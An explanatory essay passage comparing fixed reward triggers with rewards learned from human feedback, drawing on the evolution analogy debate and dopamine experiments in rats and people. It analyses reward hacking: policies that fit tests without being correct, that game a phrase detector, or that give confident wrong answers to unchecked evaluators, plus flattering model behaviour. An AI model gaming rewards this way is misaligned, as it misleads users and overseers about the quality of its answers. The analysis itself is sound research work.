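The faulty program therefore passes about 73% of the time. With 50 tests, it would still pass about 12% of the time. A developer who knows the common mistakes can do better with one well-chosen test, such as 91. Testing all 100 numbers would catch this program but not one that stores the 100 expected outputs and gives wrong answers above 100. The gap between passing the tests and being correct matters more during training, because a policy can learn to write programs that fit the tests, as Wen and colleagues' policy did.

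Correct programs can also fail tests. A test may require the output "True" when the instructions never said whether to print "True" or "yes", or it may require a list in one particular order when any order would do. Running the program again won't help, since it will fail every time.

A test of outputs also doesn't check whether the code is readable or secure, and it usually doesn't measure how much memory the code uses. A developer can add a time limit or a security scan, but each is another fixed trigger with its own narrow condition. Readability is harder to put into a rule, so a person or a trained model would probably have to judge it.

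## How reward learned from feedback differs from a fixed trigger

A programmer can rewrite a unit test that rejects correct programs. When a reward model favours bold type, there is no line of code to correct, but a developer can collect new comparisons and retrain the model. The table compares fixed triggers with learned rewards on how they can be corrected and on four other points.

| | Fixed trigger | Reward learned from feedback |
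|---|---|---|
| Who sets the firing condition | Evolution or a programmer, before learning begins | Nobody writes it down; training fits it to people's judgements of outcomes |
| Features it can respond to | Those that a sensor or a program can measure directly | Any that the network represents and that help predict the judgements |
| New cases | The same test applies | The score depends on resemblance to the training examples |
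| Correcting errors | A programmer rewrites the rule; evolution needs generations | A developer relabels examples and retrains the network |
| Failure under optimisation | The learner passes the test without the substance | The learner finds unfamiliar outcomes that score too highly |

### Two rewards for honest answers

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer directly when it can answer correctly and to express doubt when it can't. A simple fixed trigger gives 1 point to any answer containing the words "I'm not sure". The alternative is a reward model trained on comparisons made by evaluators who like confident answers but mark down any mistake they detect. The scores below are invented, and any direct answer to a question the chatbot can't answer is wrong.

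| The policy | Phrase detector | Reward model, topics the evaluators can check | Reward model, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer, and does so directly | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Can answer, but expresses doubt | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Can't answer, and expresses doubt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Can't answer, but guesses directly | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Suppose the policy can answer 70% of questions and at first expresses doubt half the time, whether or not it can answer. Half of its answers are then honest, because 35% are direct and right and 15% express justified doubt. Under the phrase detector, the covariance between honesty and reward is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.10, so training makes honest answers less common. Once every answer contains the phrase, only 30% are honest.

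The reward model always favours the honest answer on topics the evaluators can check. On other topics it always favours direct answers, so 70% of the policy's answers are honest and the rest are confident mistakes. The learned reward does better than the fixed trigger because some of the judgements it was learned from depended on whether the answer was right. Neither reward depends on whether the policy represents its answer as true, so a lucky guess would score as well as a known fact.

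The two rewards also differ on cases nobody planned for. The phrase detector gives no reward for "Je ne suis pas sûr" in a reply to a user who writes in French, while a reward model built on a multilingual language model would probably score it much like the English phrase. But the reward model might also extend the evaluators' preference for confident answers to medical questions, where unjustified confidence does more harm.

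The developer has to correct the phrase detector by adding each missing phrase to the list, but can correct the reward model by hiring experts to judge the topics that the first evaluators couldn't check. One batch of expert labels could change the scores of many phrasings at once, though it could also change scores that were already right. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on comparisons aimed at five biases, the models disagreed with people about lists more than before.

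Anyone who reads the phrase detector's rule can predict how a policy will exploit it, but nothing comparable showed in advance that OpenAI's reward for a playful personality would favour goblins. A fixed trigger is also more reliable when it tests something very close to what makes the outcome good. A program that checks a factorisation by multiplying 7 by 13 is just as accurate when the surrounding text is strange, whereas Gao and colleagues' learned rewards became less trustworthy as policies moved away from the training data.

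### The evolution analogy

People often cite innate triggers as a warning about AI. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people now drink artificial sweeteners and use contraception, so a trained AI might likewise pursue something its developers never wanted. The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The paper is mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, but Pope applies the same argument to values.

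Pope describes evolution as a slow optimiser that contains a fast one. Evolution changes the genes that build a brain's reward circuits, and the brain learns from those circuits for a lifetime. He estimates that a brain updating twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step evolution takes. If an animal starts to learn the wrong thing, evolution cannot correct this before the animal dies, but an AI developer can choose the training data, reward particular actions and stop a run that is going badly.

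He also argues that each person learns afresh from birth, so evolution did not train people in one environment and then deploy them in another. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs with the same reward circuits and different data. Differences between them are poor evidence of how a single trained system will behave when its circumstances change.

AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut answers this kind of argument by pointing to RLHF, where developers do not usually reward each action themselves. He compares the reward model to the more hard-coded parts of the brain and the policy to the more flexible parts. He calls such analogies loose but not baseless.

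Sourbut is right about a single training run. Developers usually freeze the reward model's weights before they train the policy, so during the run the reward model is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. It therefore meets the definition of a fixed trigger for that run, and the policy can exploit its errors just as it could exploit a badly written rule.

However, a mouse has a glucose sensor because ancestors with one left more offspring, whereas a reward model is learned from people's judgements of whole answers. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, illustrates the difference with laughter. He suspects that the innate drive behind it involves particular hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus. An adult's sense of humour develops from that drive and years of experience, and a reward model approximates the adult's sense of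 humour, not the drive. So although a frozen reward model has the role of an innate circuit, its contents have more in common with learned values.

The developer can also replace the reward model much sooner. Lamparth and colleagues trained their policies on one reward model for 600 steps. A training step is not equivalent to a brain's update, but even a million-step run would have less than a thousandth as many steps as the 1.2 billion brain updates that Pope estimates.

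The advantage applies only to errors that someone notices. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the goblin habit lasted into a later model. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks agrees that developers have better control over an AI's reward and training conditions than anyone has over a human's. But he worries that a reward may systematically favour answers that look good to evaluators over answers that are good. In that case, he argues, it does not help that a network could easily learn human values.

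Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose wrote that developers are an AI's innate reward system. Byrnes found this hard to interpret, and Belrose explained that people use optimisation methods to change an AI's internal circuitry directly. She expects this to be true of many kinds of AI. Her explanation supports Pope's point that developers can correct what a system learns, but it does not answer Marks, because developers who cannot detect an error do not know which correction to make.

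The conclusion also depends on which processes one compares. Another mapping pairs evolution with the whole field of machine learning research and an animal's lifetime with one training run. In this mapping, researchers who find a bias and build a better reward model play the role of evolution, but they work faster and with foresight. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a more informative comparison than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar. His argument weakens one reason to expect learned rewards to be crude. Many reward models exist, so researchers can test directly whether learned rewards are crude instead of relying on an analogy.

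### Generalisation before and after the reward

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain how a learned component can extend an innate trigger. A large spider is a threat whether an animal sees it or only has reason to believe it is nearby. Genes can build a visual detector for a spider in view but can't build a detector for a hidden one, because no fixed pattern of light or sound indicates it. The two cases are connected only because thinking about a hidden spider involves many of the same concepts as seeing one.

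Suppose the detector gives a reward of −1 whenever a spider is visible. The animal learns to value a visible spider at −1 and, because of the shared concepts, at first values a hidden spider at −1 too. Byrnes describes this generalisation as downstream of the reward, because it happens in the animal's learned values. But a hidden spider triggers no penalty. If each experience of one corrects half the error, the value the animal gives it rises from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125. The animal therefore learns that it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

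If the reward also includes the output of a learned predictor, that predictor can respond to the overlap between the two situations and add a penalty of, say, 0.8 when the animal only believes that a spider is near. The value of the hidden spider then moves from −1 to −0.9, −0.85 and −0.825, approaching −0.8 instead of zero. The generalisation happens in the predictor, before the reward is computed, and it lasts because the penalty keeps arriving.

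The example slightly overstates the forgetting, because hidden spiders sometimes come back into view and an ordinary learner would take that into account. If half of them reappeared immediately, the value of a hidden spider would settle at −0.5 even without the predictor. But the learner would no longer assign a negative value to spiders that stay out of sight.

The predictor needs some protection from the same forgetting, because if it learned at every moment, it too would learn that the visual detector does not fire when the spider is hidden. In his account of compassion, Byrnes proposes a solution in which innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a predictor that recognises other people, and the brain updates this predictor only while those cues are present. At other times the predictor keeps working but stops learning, so the thought of an absent friend's suffering can still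 hurt. Byrnes describes the account as oversimplified, and it remains a hypothesis about the brain.

A reward model generalises upstream, because it extends contractors' judgements to answers they never saw. A policy generalises downstream when training on some prompts changes its behaviour on others. The phrase detector for honesty, which rewards "I'm not sure" but not "I'm uncertain", allows only downstream generalisation. A policy trained on it might begin to write "I'm uncertain" as well, but further training would tend to remove that phrase because it gets no reward. If a reward model scored both phrases highly, the policy would keep using both.

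Mistakes can persist in the same way. If a reward model extends a preference for lists to requests where a list is useless, the policy receives real reward for the useless lists, and more training strengthens the habit. If only the policy overextends the preference, an accurate reward can correct it, provided the policy writes such lists during training. A developer can often tell whether the reward model is at fault by having it score answers with and without the feature in the new setting. The goblin habit, for example, spread beyond the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI had applied the reward for it only there, so that reward did not directly reinforce the habit elsewhere.

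Marks gives an example in which the reward is always right but the policy may still learn the wrong thing. Suppose that throughout training, users press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. The policy could learn to value either the users' happiness or the button press, and Marks thinks it is not obvious which. A better reward model would not determine which one it learns, because both values are consistent with every reward the policy has received.

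Byrnes's predictor also responds to a person's thoughts, whereas an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets a reward at that moment from the thought alone, with no change in behaviour. To respond to a policy's thoughts, a reward model would also need the policy's internal states as input.

### When only the flavour of a reward changes

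A standard RLHF score and the prediction error in Dayan's model of taste are both single numbers. Experiments on dopamine suggest that brains may learn from something more detailed. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. If they signalled only value, replacing an expected reward with a different but equally good one should leave their firing unchanged.

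Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting a reward's sensory features, as well as its value. *Hot Off the Press!* (2018), a bulletin from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, where the team worked, describes the known value signal as a special case of a broader signal that also covers errors about sensory features. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* and examined which brain regions the signal depends on.

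In their task, a rat smells one of three odours and then goes to one of two wells. One odour means that the left well has a reward, another that the right well does, and the third lets the rat choose. One well gives three drops of flavoured milk and the other gives one, with chocolate milk in one well and vanilla in the other. After a block of trials, the experimenters swap only the number of drops. After another block, they swap only the flavours. Then they repeat both swaps.

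In five rats with intact brains, the team recorded 80 neurons that looked like dopamine neurons, of which 46 fired more when a reward arrived. These neurons responded to an unexpected extra drop and fired below their usual rate when an expected drop failed to arrive, as the value account predicts. They also fired more when the flavour changed, whether the reward was large or small. This increase was largest just after the change and faded as the rats learned what to expect.

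A related study, *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, found no sign that the rats preferred one flavour, which could otherwise explain the result. Rats in a separate group drank equal amounts of chocolate and vanilla milk, and those performing the task chose wells by the number of drops, not the flavour. A preference for chocolate would also predict less firing at the well that switched to vanilla.

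Takahashi and colleagues then tested rats with damage to either the hippocampus, a region important for memory, or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that represents expected outcomes. In rats with hippocampal damage, dopamine neurons on the damaged side of the brain did not respond to the change of flavour. In rats with orbitofrontal damage, these neurons responded strongly to the milk both before and after the swap, as though every drop were a surprise. The researchers infer that the orbitofrontal cortex predicts which reward is coming, and that the hippocampus supports such predictions but does not make them.

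In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, Howard and Kahnt reported a similar signal in people. A later review, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, describes the design. Hungry volunteers learned that certain symbols predicted a food odour, such as strawberry or potato chips, at low or high intensity. They preferred stronger odours but liked the two foods equally. The experimenters then sometimes changed the food and sometimes the intensity, while a scanner recorded midbrain activity.

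These recordings show only that dopamine activity accompanies a change in flavour. Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward*, tested whether learning depends on that activity. When they used light to block brief bursts of dopamine activity in rats, the rats no longer learned from an unexpected extra reward or from a change in flavour.

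It is less clear whether the signal specifies what changed. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker and colleagues (2019) used grape and tropical punch drinks that rats liked equally. They report that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons identified the unexpected flavour, even though a single neuron's rate might indicate only surprise. A reviewer of their paper noted that stimulation with light activates many dopamine neurons together and destroys any fine pattern, yet can still promote learning about a reward's sensory features. The dopamine signal may therefore permit learning while other circuits supply the details.

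Researchers also disagree about why dopamine neurons respond to flavour at all. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, set out several readings:

- Different dopamine neurons may track the value of different kinds of reward. A switch from chocolate to vanilla would then produce a negative error in one group and a positive error in another.
- Dopamine may signal salience, which is how strongly an event stands out.
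- It may help the brain work out which events cause which.
- It may signal errors in predicting any feature of the world, with value as one feature among many.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested the broadest of these interpretations without food or any other reward. Fourteen rats experienced cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D. At first, all four cues produced similar dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives input from midbrain dopamine neurons. The response to every cue shrank with repetition, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict. In five other rats, the researchers then reversed the order, and the responses to B and D returned immediately. Neither habituation nor a fixed level of salience can explain that recovery, because the cues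 had not changed.

This is a problem for models in which each dopamine neuron tracks the value of one kind of reward, since these cues had no value during that phase. Dudhabhate and Costa say the field may be about to extend the standard theory or abandon it, though Costa is not impartial because he led the experiment with neutral cues. Part of the disagreement may come from treating dopamine as one system. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes a separate signal in mice, at the tail of the striatum, that strengthens repeated pairings of a sound with an action. That signal alone could not support learning about reward.

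None of this shows that an innate reward credits substance more accurately than a reward model does. Changing the flavour changed what the rats expected but not which well they chose. The nearest equivalent in a language model is pretraining, where each error is about which token came next, regardless of the text's value. Expecting a specific reward helps when the value of that reward changes. A rat that expects chocolate in the left well can avoid the well as soon as chocolate has made it ill, whereas a rat that has learned only that the left well is good must return and be disappointed first.
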